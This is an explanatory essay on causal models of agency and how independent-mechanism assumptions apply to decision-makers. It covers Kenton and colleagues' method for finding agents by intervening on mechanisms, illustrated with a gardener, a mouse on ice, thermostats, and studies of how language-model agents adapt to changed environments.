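Choosing between these assumptions means weighing what they let us represent against what they let us infer. We can't represent Mr Jones without mechanism edges. Allowing those edges everywhere lets us represent anything, but then finding that a mechanism responds to others gives no evidence about whether it belongs to an agent. Decision-only dependence supports the most direct inference, since any mechanism that responds to another must be a decision rule. It is also the easier of the two middle assumptions to violate, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of a recommender system whose utility mechanism changes when users' behaviour changes.

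### How agents choose their rules

A mechanism edge into a decision rule shows that the rule can respond to that mechanism, but not how. Hammond and colleagues specify how with a rationality relation for each decision. Given the values of the mechanisms that the agent responds to, the relation gives the set of decision rules that the agent might choose, which must contain at least one rule.

The usual choice is the best-response relation. If D is one of an agent's decisions, then

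π is in r(m) exactly when π maximises the agent's expected utility, given m

where m stands for the values of all the other mechanisms, including the rules for the agent's other decisions and those of other agents. For Mr Jones, let q be the probability that unwatered grass is green. Watering is worth 0.7 and not watering is worth q, so r contains only "always water" when q is below 0.7 and only "never water" when q is above it. When q is exactly 0.7, r contains both rules and every way of randomising between them. This is why Hammond and colleagues use a relation instead of a function, which would have to pick one. Kenton and colleagues do want a single answer, so they assume that agents have a fixed order of preference among equally good rules. This also stops agents from switching rules for no reason, which an experimenter might mistake for adaptation.

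Other relations describe less careful agents. Suppose Mr Jones accepts any rule within 0.2 of the best. Watering the new grass falls short by only 0.15, so he might keep doing it, and we could no longer predict from the type of grass whether he will. If he only accepts rules within 0.1, he will stop. A relation can even describe an agent that acts at random or tries to do as badly as possible, so "rationality" here means little more than a method of choosing. A relation can also describe a timer, if it contains the same single rule whatever the other mechanisms are.

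With several agents, a rational outcome is a set of decision rules that satisfies all the relations at once. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, these outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the game, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own rule. There may be several rational outcomes, or none, so a question about an intervention's effects can have more than one answer.

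Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker went, but not whether the worker is lazy, and decides whether to offer a job. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning away a hard worker. In one kind of equilibrium, nobody goes to university, the firm hires people who didn't go, and the worker's expected utility is 5. In another, everybody goes, the firm hires graduates, and the worker's expected utility is 3.5. There is also an equilibrium in which half of the hard workers go.

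Now suppose that somebody makes the worker go to university. If the firm doesn't know about this when it chooses its rule (an object-level intervention), the result depends on which equilibrium the two were in. In an equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate, so any rule for graduates is a best response, including one that rejects them all, and so the worker's expected utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm knows in advance that every worker will go (a mechanism intervention), it learns nothing from a degree. Hiring a worker is then worth 0.5 to the firm on average and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so its only best response is to hire everybody, which gives the worker an expected utility of 3.5.

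### Which mechanisms matter to a decision

Decision-only dependence allows edges into a decision rule from every other mechanism, but many of these would be unnecessary. Suppose we add a water meter to Mr Jones's garden, and its reading has no effect on his utility. He has no reason to change his decision rule if the meter becomes less accurate. We can often find unnecessary edges from the graph alone.

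In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch defined one decision rule as strategically relevant to another if changing the first can make an optimal choice of the second no longer optimal. They also gave a graphical test for this, called s-reachability. Hammond and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both extend the test to the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. To find out whether the mechanism of V matters to a decision D:

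1. Draw the object-level graph and add M_V as a new parent of V, with no mechanism edges.
2. Find the agent's utility nodes that are descendants of D.
3. Check whether D and its parents together d-separate M_V from those utility nodes. If they don't, V is s-reachable from D, and its mechanism is strategically relevant.

The test conditions on D and its parents because the agent already knows what it has observed and which action it is considering. A mechanism is relevant only if it carries further information about the agent's utility. In the garden, the path M_G → G → U is open, so the type of grass is relevant. The path from the meter's mechanism is blocked because it meets the arrow from K at the meter reading, a collider that Mr Jones doesn't condition on.

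In the umbrella example, which mechanisms are relevant to the decision rule can depend on what the agent observes. When the agent sees only a forecast, the probability of rain and the forecast's accuracy are both relevant, because they affect how likely rain is after a given forecast. The forecast's mechanism, which sets its accuracy, and the weather both have arrows into the forecast, so seeing the forecast opens the path between them.

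Now suppose that the agent looks out of the window and sees the weather itself. The weather is then a parent of the decision, so it blocks the path from the weather's mechanism to the utility. The agent's best policy is to take the umbrella when it rains and leave it when it is dry, however often it rains, so the probability of rain is no longer strategically relevant.

There is an exception if the agent cares only about expected utility. In a town where it never rains, the rule "leave the umbrella at home when it rains" has the same expected utility as "take the umbrella when it rains", because the agent never has to follow either. Both rules are best responses there, but only the second is a best response in a town where it sometimes rains. Hammond and colleagues therefore have a second test, for best-response relevance. A mechanism passes if it is s-reachable or if it is d-connected to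 the decision's parents when we condition on nothing. The second condition covers mechanisms that affect which situations the agent will face.

Strategic relevance assumes that agents choose sensibly even in situations that never arise, which game theorists call subgame perfection. Best-response relevance does not require this. In the job market example, the proportion of lazy workers is best-response relevant to the worker's decision rule but not strategically relevant, because workers already know whether they are lazy.

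Both tests concern direct dependence. The worker's university costs don't matter to the firm if it already knows the worker's rule, so there is no edge from the worker's utility mechanism to the firm's rule. But changing these costs can affect whom the firm hires by changing which workers go to university. The graph shows this as a path with two mechanism edges, one from the worker's utility mechanism to the worker's rule and one from there to the firm's rule.

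If a mechanism passes the test, changing it would change the agent's choice for at least some numbers. A particular change may still have no effect. If Mr Jones's new grass were green 60% of the time without water, he would keep watering, because 60% is below his threshold of 70%. An experimenter who tried only this type of grass would wrongly conclude that his rule doesn't depend on the grass.

### Does ICM apply only where there are no agents?

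Kenton and colleagues argue that a mechanism violates ICM if it is an agent's decision rule or is strategically relevant to one. They conclude that ICM and the methods based on it apply only when no agents help to generate the data. They expect this to rule out much sociological data, as well as data from AI systems still learning by trial and error. If they are right, many methods for finding causes would be unsuitable for most of economics and social science.

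The first part of the argument is correct. Changing the grass changes Mr Jones's rule, so the influence claim is false. If we see him water, we can infer that q is at most 0.7, so the information claim is also false. One adaptive agent is enough to make ICM false of the whole system.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a mechanism can affect others without being affected by them. To use what we know about the grass in another garden, we only need its mechanism to stay the same when other things change. An edge into M_G could prevent that, but decision-only dependence rules out such edges. The edge M_G → M_K is harmless here because it points away from M_G.

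People decide where to build the weather stations in Schölkopf and colleagues' example, and they may avoid very cold places. The distribution of the stations' altitudes would then depend on how temperature falls with height, so by Kenton and colleagues' criterion neither mechanism would obey ICM. But anyone who had learned in Austria how temperature depends on altitude could still use this knowledge in Switzerland.

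If only decision rules depend on other mechanisms, the non-decision mechanisms can also remain independent of one another. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a garden has the old or the new grass, and a separate toss determines whether watering costs its gardener 0.2 or 0.7. Watering increases the probability of green grass by 0.6 with the old type and 0.05 with the new, so gardeners water only if they have the old grass and the lower cost. Their decision rule depends on both mechanisms, but knowing the cost of watering in a garden still doesn't help us predict its grass type.

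This independence can disappear if the data include only agents who behave in a certain way. Three quarters of the gardeners never water, and two thirds of these have the new grass. If we learn that a gardener who never waters has a low cost of watering, they must have the new grass, since they would otherwise have watered. If we learn that they have a high cost, the probability is 50%. The decision rule is a collider between the two mechanisms, and selecting gardeners by their rule opens the path between them. A researcher who surveyed only people without sprinklers would find that the two mechanisms are dependent, even though neither affects the other.

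Methods based on ICM are also likely to fail when the supposed cause is a decision. Among gardeners with a low cost of watering, those with the old grass always water and those with the new grass never do. The distribution of the cause therefore reveals the mechanism of the effect, as it would if clinics with more infections bought better tests.

So it makes sense to apply ICM to particular mechanisms instead of accepting or rejecting it for a whole system. Kenton and colleagues hope that finding the mechanism edges will help researchers apply ICM to the right systems, but researchers could also use those edges to identify which mechanisms within a system are safe to treat as independent. Kenton and colleagues also accept that it is often reasonable to assume that nothing affects the non-decision mechanisms.

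Letting only decision rules depend on other mechanisms allows the non-decision mechanisms to be independent but doesn't guarantee it. The assumption restricts the arrows between mechanisms, so it mainly concerns whether one influences another. Knowing one mechanism can still tell us about another that it doesn't influence. For example, two types of grass with a common ancestor may respond to water in similar ways. This is Lange and Kording's objection to the claim that mechanisms give no information about each other, and it applies even without agents. The question doesn't arise in Hammond and colleagues' games, because the agents know the values of all the non-decision mechanisms from the start.

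Kenton and colleagues' warning is most convincing when a model leaves decisions out. They point out that if a model omits a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, their method will classify those variables as decisions. Suppose a researcher records how green Mr Jones's lawn is but not whether he waters it. If the cost of watering rises from 0.2 to 0.7, he stops watering the old grass, and the lawn goes from being green 90% of the time to 30%. In the researcher's model, the mechanism for greenness has responded to the cost of watering, although the grass hasn't changed. Social surveys leave out most of the decisions people make, so many of their variables could respond to other mechanisms in this way. A researcher who assumes decision-only dependence in such a survey therefore has to check that the model includes the decisions that matter and correctly labels the ones it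 includes.

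## Inferring decisions and goals from interventions on mechanisms

The graph of Mr Jones's garden labelled watering as his decision and his utility as what he cared about. Researchers studying an unfamiliar system may not know which of its parts make decisions, or what those parts are trying to achieve. Kenton and colleagues experiment on an unlabelled system to find out which mechanisms respond to changes in others, then use the pattern of responses to identify decisions and goals.

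### Agents as systems that would adapt

By their definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

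The definition develops the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move agents to act. It depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, unlike definitions based only on what a system actually does. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed treating a system as an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by mentioning an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too simple to shorten. They also object that the proposal may count the rock as an agent, because the objective of blocking the pipe fits its behaviour perfectly.

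### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 its final position (X) is the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

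The object-level arrows are D → X → U. The number p describes the mechanism of X. The graph has no node for the location of the cheese, so q belongs to the mechanism of U, which determines how likely the mouse is to find cheese in each position.

A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

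0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left gives 0.30, so the mouse goes right. Now suppose the experimenters change q to 0.1 and keep it there long enough for the mouse to learn. Going right gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, going left gives 0.70, and the mouse switches to going left. In general, the advantage of going right over going left is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

So going right is best if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and going left is best if one is above and the other below.

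A clockwork mouse that always turned right would keep turning right, just as the sprinkler timer keeps running when somebody covers the lawn, and the mouse's success rate would fall to 30%.

### Finding the arrows

The first stage of the method draws the mechanised graph. Here it has six variables: D, X and U, and their mechanisms M_D (the decision rule), M_X (which sets p) and M_U (which sets q). For every ordered pair of variables W and V, a procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery works as follows:

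1. Intervene to fix every variable except W and V.
2. Change W, and check whether the distribution of V changes.
3. Repeat this with other changes to W and other values of the fixed variables. If V ever responds, draw an arrow from W to V.

Fixing the other variables stops indirect effects from producing arrows. Moving the cheese changes where the mouse ends up only because the mouse chooses differently. Once the experimenters fix that choice, moving the cheese has no effect on the mouse's position, so there is no arrow from M_U to X.

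The experimenters should also try several values of p. If they fixed p at 0.5, the mouse would be equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chose, so it would have no reason to respond to the cheese.

Of the 30 ordered pairs in this example, seven get arrows. Two are the object-level arrows D → X and X → U, three run from the mechanisms to the variables they govern, and two are the mechanism edges M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D. There is no arrow from M_D to M_X, because training the mouse to go left doesn't change the ice. There is no arrow from X to M_D either, because the mouse has already settled on its rule by the time somebody picks it up in a single round and puts it on the left.

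Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right graph. The proof follows directly from the meaning of an arrow from W to V, which is that V can respond to W when everything else is fixed. The procedure is harder to carry out in practice. To measure a decision rule, the experimenters have to watch many rounds after the mouse has finished learning, and exact measurement would require infinitely many.

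In a discussion below Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of ordered pairs does grow this way, and 20 variables form 380 pairs. But if all the variables have two values, showing that one never responds to another could require trying all 262,144 settings of the other 18. Faster procedures exist, though they often need further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number, which he expected would usually preserve whether a system contains any agents, but not how many.

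### Separating goals from means

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The second stage distinguishes the goal from the means by looking for terminal edges. These edges remain when the source variable's effects are cut and disappear when the responding variable's effects are cut.

The edge M_U → M_D passes both tests. The first test requires no cuts because U has no children. The mouse switches sides when q changes from 0.9 to 0.1. For the second test, the experimenters cut D off from X, perhaps with a moving floor that carries the mouse to the right 75% of the time whichever way it sets off. The mouse then gets the cheese 70% of the time when q is 0.9 and 30% of the time when q is 0.1. Its choice doesn't affect these chances, so it has no reason to change its rule.

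The edge M_X → M_D fails the first test. To cut X off from U, the experimenters give the mouse cheese half the time, wherever the mouse is. The mouse then no longer cares whether it slips 25% or 75% of the time, so its decision rule stops responding to p.

If the mouse also liked the right-hand square for its warmth, it would keep responding to p after this cut. The edge from M_X would then be terminal, which would correctly show that the mouse values its position for its own sake.

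### From edges to labels

For every terminal edge from M_W to M_V, the last stage labels V a decision and W a utility. All other object-level variables are chance nodes. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, M_U → M_D, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node. Removing the mechanism variables leaves the influence diagram D → X → U.

The method assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms. If two mice were looking for separate pieces of cheese, the terminal edges would form two unconnected groups, so the method would find two agents. If a system has no mechanism edges, like a lawn with a sprinkler timer, the method finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

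These labels identify which variables an agent cares about, but not which values it prefers. A mouse that hated cheese would go left when q is 0.9 and right when q is 0.1, and the method would produce the same graph as for a mouse that liked cheese. We have to look at the rules the mice choose to tell them apart. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, points out that a system may learn to minimise a variable or keep it at a particular value. The modeller can then construct a utility variable as a function of the original one. But intervening on the new variable's mechanism makes no sense, because the modeller chose that mechanism.

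The point at which an agent changes its rule can reveal more. Suppose we give Mr Jones a series of grasses that are all green with probability 0.9 when watered, but are increasingly likely to be green without water. He stops watering when that second probability passes 0.7. If green grass has utility 1 for him, watering must have utility −0.2.

We can also use an agent's choices to learn about its environment. If we gradually raise the cost of watering the old grass, Mr Jones stops when the cost passes 0.6, because watering increases the probability of green grass by 0.6. If we know his utility, we could infer this increase from the cost at which he stops, without seeing the lawn.

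*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) turns this idea into an algorithm that intervenes on hidden variables and observes only how one decision responds. The algorithm requires the agent's utility and a list of the variables in the environment. In simulated decisions about whether to give a patient a pain-relief drug, it found the correct causal structure in about 90% of randomly generated cases. It did so even when the agent was allowed to choose wrongly after interventions that reduced the stakes to less than 30% of their original size.

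Whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal also depends on which other variables are in the model. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision, the thermometer is a chance node and correctness is a utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer a decision, while leaving out only correctness makes the thermometer a utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, since the designer wants correct readings, so wants a particular thermometer, and so draws a particular blueprint.

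### What observation alone can miss

Suppose researchers can't intervene but have records of many mice. For each mouse, p and q are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every mouse has learned its best rule.

Half of all mice go right, and so do half of the mice with p = 0.75, because q is equally likely to be above or below one half. The same is true for any other value of p except one half, where the mouse is indifferent, and it is true of q as well. We therefore learn nothing about p alone or q alone from a mouse's decision rule, only whether they are on the same side of one half. For example, if a mouse goes right and p is 0.75, q must be above one half.

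This is a problem for Kenton and colleagues' argument that agents violate the information claim, which they word as saying that knowing one mechanism gives no knowledge of any other. They say agents violate it because their mechanisms are correlated with those that matter to them. Here the decision rule isn't correlated with either mechanism alone. The information claim fails only in a stronger form, which says that knowing several mechanisms together gives no knowledge of the rest.

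The exact balance is unlikely in practice. Mice usually end up closer to where they meant to go than to the opposite side, so suppose that p is above one half for 90% of them. If a mouse goes right, there is a 90% chance that q is above one half, so the decision rule and the cheese mechanism are strongly correlated. But in the balanced case, a researcher looking for pairs of mechanisms that share information would find none, even though every mouse would respond if an experimenter fixed p at 0.75 and moved the cheese.

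### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method labels a system correctly under five assumptions:

1. Connect each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect by a path that doesn't pass through another of that agent's utilities. The connected groups this produces must correspond exactly to the agents, and each group must contain at least one decision and one utility.
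2. After any set of mechanism interventions, every agent maximises its expected utility, even in situations that never arise.
3. Every agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules.
4. Only decision rules have incoming terminal edges. This is the terminal-edge restriction.
5. Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents, or take any constant value if it has no parents.

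Theorem 1 states that if a system satisfies all five, the method recovers its true influence diagram, including the arrows, the labels, and each agent's decisions and utilities.

These are strong assumptions. The fifth requires that the experimenters can make a floor that always sends the mouse the wrong way, and can give the mouse any decision rule. The second excludes mice that learn badly. Kenton and colleagues are more concerned about the first, which excludes some cases they would like to cover, such as two agents with the same utility.

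The method can find a decision under milder conditions. The model must include the agent's utility or something that leads to it, and the agent must care about this enough for it to affect the agent's behaviour. Experimenters must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to those changes. But under these conditions alone, the method may also label non-decisions as decisions. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues similarly write that a mechanism that adapts to another "may belong to a decision node", and they give exact criteria only for ideal game-theoretic players.

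### How the proof works

The arrows are the easiest part to infer. Leave-one-out discovery finds all of them except, possibly, the information links into decisions, because an agent might ignore something it can observe. By assumption 5, the experimenters can give the agent a rule that uses everything it observes, and leave-one-out discovery then finds these links too.

Next, the proof shows that the method finds every decision. Let D be a decision with two options, 0 and 1:

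1. By assumption 1, some path leads from D to one of the same agent's utilities, U, without passing through another.
2. By assumption 5, the experimenters can make each variable on this path copy the one before it, and make all other variables ignore D. U is then 1 if the agent chooses 1, and 0 if it chooses 0.
3. By assumption 2, the agent chooses 1.
4. The experimenters reverse the last step, so that U is 1 only if the agent chooses 0. The agent now chooses 0, so its rule has responded to M_U. This remains true if U is cut off from any children it has.
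5. If the experimenters cut D off from its children, every rule is equally good. By assumption 3, the agent sticks to the same one whatever happens to M_U.

The edge M_U → M_D is therefore terminal, and the method labels D a decision. For the mouse, the experimenters would remove the ice, so that p is 1, and then change the cheese's location from always right to always left.

The proof also has to show that the method never labels anything else a decision. In the proof, if V is a chance or utility node, an edge into M_V may pass the first test for being terminal but will fail the second "by Assumption 4". The paper gives no further argument, and none is possible, because Assumption 4 is the claim that only decision rules have incoming terminal edges. The paper therefore stipulates, rather than proves, that the method never mistakes a chance node for a decision.

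The method finds every utility for the same reason it finds every decision, since assumption 1 gives each utility a decision that can affect it. To show that it finds no false utilities, suppose there is a terminal edge from M_W to M_V, but W is not a utility. By assumption 4, V is a decision. By assumptions 2 and 3, its rule changes only if a change in M_W affects the agent's expected utility. All the other mechanisms are fixed, so M_W can affect expected utility only through W. But W isn't a utility, and the experimenters have cut it off from its children, so it can't affect expected utility. This proof by contradiction is a real argument about goals, but it too needs assumption 4, because a chance node has no expected utility to maximise.

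Finally, a terminal edge runs from a utility to a decision exactly when assumption 1 connects that decision to that utility. The connected groups are therefore the same, and each belongs to one agent.

### What could support the terminal-edge restriction?

If "decision" just means a variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, the restriction is true by definition, and the theorem doesn't show that the method finds agents in a more ordinary sense. If "decision" means something a system does in pursuit of a goal, the restriction is an empirical claim that could be false.

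In a variation on the two linked sprinkler timers, a controller checks whether the second timer has any effect on the second lawn. If it does, the controller copies the first timer's setting to the second. Otherwise, it switches the second timer to "short". The second timer still responds to the first when the first is cut off from its own lawn. But when the second timer is cut off from the second lawn, the check fails and the second timer stops responding to the first. The edge between the timers is therefore terminal, so the method labels the second timer a decision and the first timer one of its utilities, even though the controller copies the setting whether or not this benefits either lawn.

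The controller's designer may have had a goal, but that goal need not have anything to do with how the first timer is set, and a wiring fault could produce the same behaviour with no goal behind it.

In a system that changes over time, a mechanism may settle on a value without having been designed to optimise anything. Ånestrand similarly argues that we shouldn't then call the variable it governs a decision. The terminal-edge tests can't identify such cases by themselves, because they show only whether a mechanism changes, not whether the change is an improvement.

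Three kinds of evidence would help. The best is knowledge of how a mechanism came to respond. In software, we can often see whether a program updates a rule based on its results or just copies a number from elsewhere. The second is control experiments on devices that we fully understand and that pursue no goals. If the tests rarely found terminal edges in such devices, we could be more confident about results for similar systems. The third is whether a single goal explains all the responses. For example, the mouse should go right when p and q are on the same side of one half, and left otherwise. The controller fails this test. If somebody rewired the second timer so that "long" gave less water than "short", a gardener who wanted both lawns equally wet would change its setting, but the controller would keep copying.

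The restriction is still a reasonable starting point. If a mechanism responds only when its variable has effects, something is usually sensitive to those effects, and goal-seeking is a common reason for this. But the restriction needs to be checked in each kind of system, and Theorem 1 can't be used to check it.

### Converting the graphs back

We can also turn an influence diagram into a mechanised graph. For the mouse's diagram, we give each variable a mechanism, then use the test for strategic relevance to find the edges between mechanisms. Changes to p and q can both affect the mouse's utility even once we know its choice, so M_X and M_U both get edges into M_D. An edge from a variable's mechanism is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's utilities and the agent's decision can affect it along a path that doesn't pass through another of its utilities. Only the edge from M_U is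 terminal, so we get the same mechanised graph as from the experiments.

Theorem 2 states that if we convert an influence diagram that satisfies the five assumptions to a mechanised graph and then convert that back, we get the original diagram. Theorem 3 concerns the opposite round trip, from a mechanised graph to an influence diagram and back. It requires that the mechanised graph come from a system that satisfies the five assumptions, and that every mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge also have an incoming terminal edge.

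This condition excludes linkages that an influence diagram can't represent, like the one between the original timers, so we can reconstruct every mechanism edge from the diagram.

Kenton and colleagues describe the mechanised graph as a physical representation of a system and the influence diagram as a decision-theoretic one. When the conditions of Theorem 3 hold, we can convert either one into the other without losing information.

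### Mechanisms that nobody can change

The method assumes that experimenters can change mechanisms as well as ordinary variables. This is easy with ice and cheese, but much harder with Mr Jones's tastes or the way a whole economy responds to interest rates.

One objection is that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and our only evidence about it is the behaviour of the variable it governs, the mechanism may be the modeller's invention. Somebody who sees a coin land heads 60 times out of 100 might write down a bias of 0.6, but that number could just summarise the tosses. Similarly, an arrow between two such mechanisms might only describe how the modeller's beliefs fit together. Kenton and colleagues partly accept the objection. They advise modellers to make sure they know how to measure and intervene on each variable, including each mechanism, because its causal relationships are otherwise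 ill-defined.

Their best reply comes from repeated situations, in which mechanism edges summarise ordinary causes and effects. They consider an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from what it wins:

1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice and a reward. Add the algorithm's policy and the machines' odds in each round.
2. Draw arrows from the first round's choice and reward to the second round's policy, because the algorithm learns from them.
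3. Remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph. The path from the first round's odds, through the reward, to the second round's policy becomes a direct arrow.
4. Merge the two policies into one variable and the two sets of odds into another. Intervening on a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, and observing it means observing it in the second.

The result is a mechanism edge from the odds to the policy. The odds affect what the algorithm wins, which affects how it plays later, so this dependence is not an assumption added by the modeller.

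This derivation shows where the edges come from, but it starts with a policy and a set of odds in each round, so it doesn't fully explain what makes something a mechanism. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Ryan Carey objected that we need to know which variables are policies before we can apply the definition to a physical system. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, agreed that the method depends on how variables are divided into mechanisms and others, but argued that a repeated game provides a natural division.

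The number of agents we find may depend on which variables we treat as mechanisms. Ånestrand imagines two algorithms that learn together. If we treat both of their policies as mechanisms, we may find two agents. If we treat one policy as an ordinary variable, we may find a single agent whose environment includes the other algorithm. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more general objection that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only in the version with them. For example, we could treat all six of the mouse's variables as ordinary ones and keep the seven arrows between them. The model would make the same predictions, but the method would find no agent because there would be no mechanism edges.

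Another reply is that experiments can clarify a concept even if nobody can carry them out. Everitt said that the work's main value was conceptual, and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed. This is a fair defence when we have a well-tested theory of what would happen. Nobody can double the Moon's mass, but physicists can calculate what that would do to the tides. We have no comparable theory of how Mr Jones would behave with different tastes, so a claim about the edges into his decision rule would be much more speculative.

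As a third possibility, MacDermott and colleagues suggest defining dependence without interventions, through algorithmic information theory, which Janzing and Schölkopf use to compare descriptions of mechanisms. This would answer the objection that such dependence has no meaning, but it wouldn't be enough to identify agents. Shared information has no direction, so it can't by itself show which mechanism is responding to the other. The tests for terminal edges also depend on what happens when we cut a variable off from its effects, which we can't learn by measuring the information two mechanisms share.

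## Thermostats, trained policies and groups as test cases

The mouse on the ice is an easy case because it makes its own choices and learns from the results. Other systems are harder to classify. A thermostat responds to its surroundings but follows a rule that someone else chose, and a country may seem to pursue a goal that none of its citizens has.

### Thermostats and their designers

Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler that uses the same switch. When the room drops to 18°C, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but not to the change in what its switch does, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have reversed the wiring if they had known the switch would control a cooler,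 so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

The two verdicts concern different mechanisms. Let T be the room's temperature, A whether the switch is on, and B how the designers wired the thermostat. If the model includes B, the mechanism of A is P(a | t, b), which describes how a thermostat with a particular wiring behaves. This stays the same whatever the switch controls, and only the designers' rule for choosing B changes. If the model leaves B out, and the designers chose the wiring without knowing the room's temperature, the mechanism of A is

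P(a | t) = ∑ P(b) · P(a | t, b), summed over the possible wirings b

This includes the designers' choice. The probability that the switch is on in a cold room is 1 if they know it controls a heater and 0 if they know it controls a cooler. The mechanism of A now responds to what the switch does, so the switch counts as a decision.

The same reasoning explains why the thermometer in the earlier example was a chance node in one model and a decision in another. The thermometer's mechanism describes how builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer if the blueprint is in the model, but which thermometers get built if it isn't. Kenton and colleagues point out that the models don't contradict each other, because the same name refers to a different thing in each.

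In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. To call something an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its environment begins, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. To show that even the boundary can be unclear, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or of the surroundings.

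Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong for the thermostat. A householder about to replace a heater needs to know whether the thermostat on the wall will adapt, while a government planning to phase out heaters needs to know whether manufacturers will adapt. Each question determines whether to include the wiring, and experiments can then give a definite answer.

### Trained policies and language models

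Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding good results. Most of these policies stop changing when training ends. Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse with the cheese usually on the right, then freeze its policy. If they move the cheese to the left, the policy still goes right, and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%. If they retrain it, it learns to go left. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

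Training can also produce a policy that copes with changes made after it is frozen. Suppose the engineers add a sign that shows which side the cheese is usually on, and vary both during training. The policy learns to follow the sign and keeps doing so once frozen. If the cheese and the sign then move from right to left, the decision rule stays "follow the sign" in a model that includes the sign, but changes from "go right" to "go left" in a model that omits it.

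A language model with fixed weights is in the same position. Its weights determine how it responds to any text, including a message about a change in its environment. Kenton and colleagues are confident that people are agents because people usually change their behaviour when told that their actions have different consequences. If telling people about a change is a fair test of whether they adapt, it should be a fair test for language models too. We could still say that a fixed model never adapts, because the same text always gives the same probabilities of each response. Abel and colleagues note that we can describe any policy this way, but we could also describe a person as a fixed function from everything they have ever experienced to what they do next. Unlike a person, a fixed model needs the message again in each new session, unless something saves it.

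Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran a test of this kind on seven language models that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers took tasks that a model had already solved and identified a condition its solution relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. They then changed the environment so that the condition no longer held, but kept the instructions and the definition of success the same. They used only changes that made the original solution fail and that GPT-5.5 could overcome at least once.

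On the largest of their three test sets, which had 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% in the original environments to 53.4% in the changed ones, when the models had no warning of the changes. When the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%.

So fixed language models often adapt when told of a change, and sometimes without being told. They rarely succeeded in the changed environments by luck, since at most 2.7% of attempts succeeded by avoiding the change altogether. Models also sometimes failed to revise their strategy after noticing the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

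Like the policy that learned to follow the sign, a model can learn during training to cope with changes it meets afterwards. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, and its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% in the original environments but only from 7.1% to 11.1% in the changed ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, its success rate reached 59.8% in the original environments and 29.5% in the changed ones.

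A change in behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a goal, because the change might be unrelated to any goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but that irrelevant cues resembling goals also affected its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues therefore also check whether a response disappears when the system's actions no longer have an effect. Singh and colleagues did not run this check.

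Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something else, which is how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

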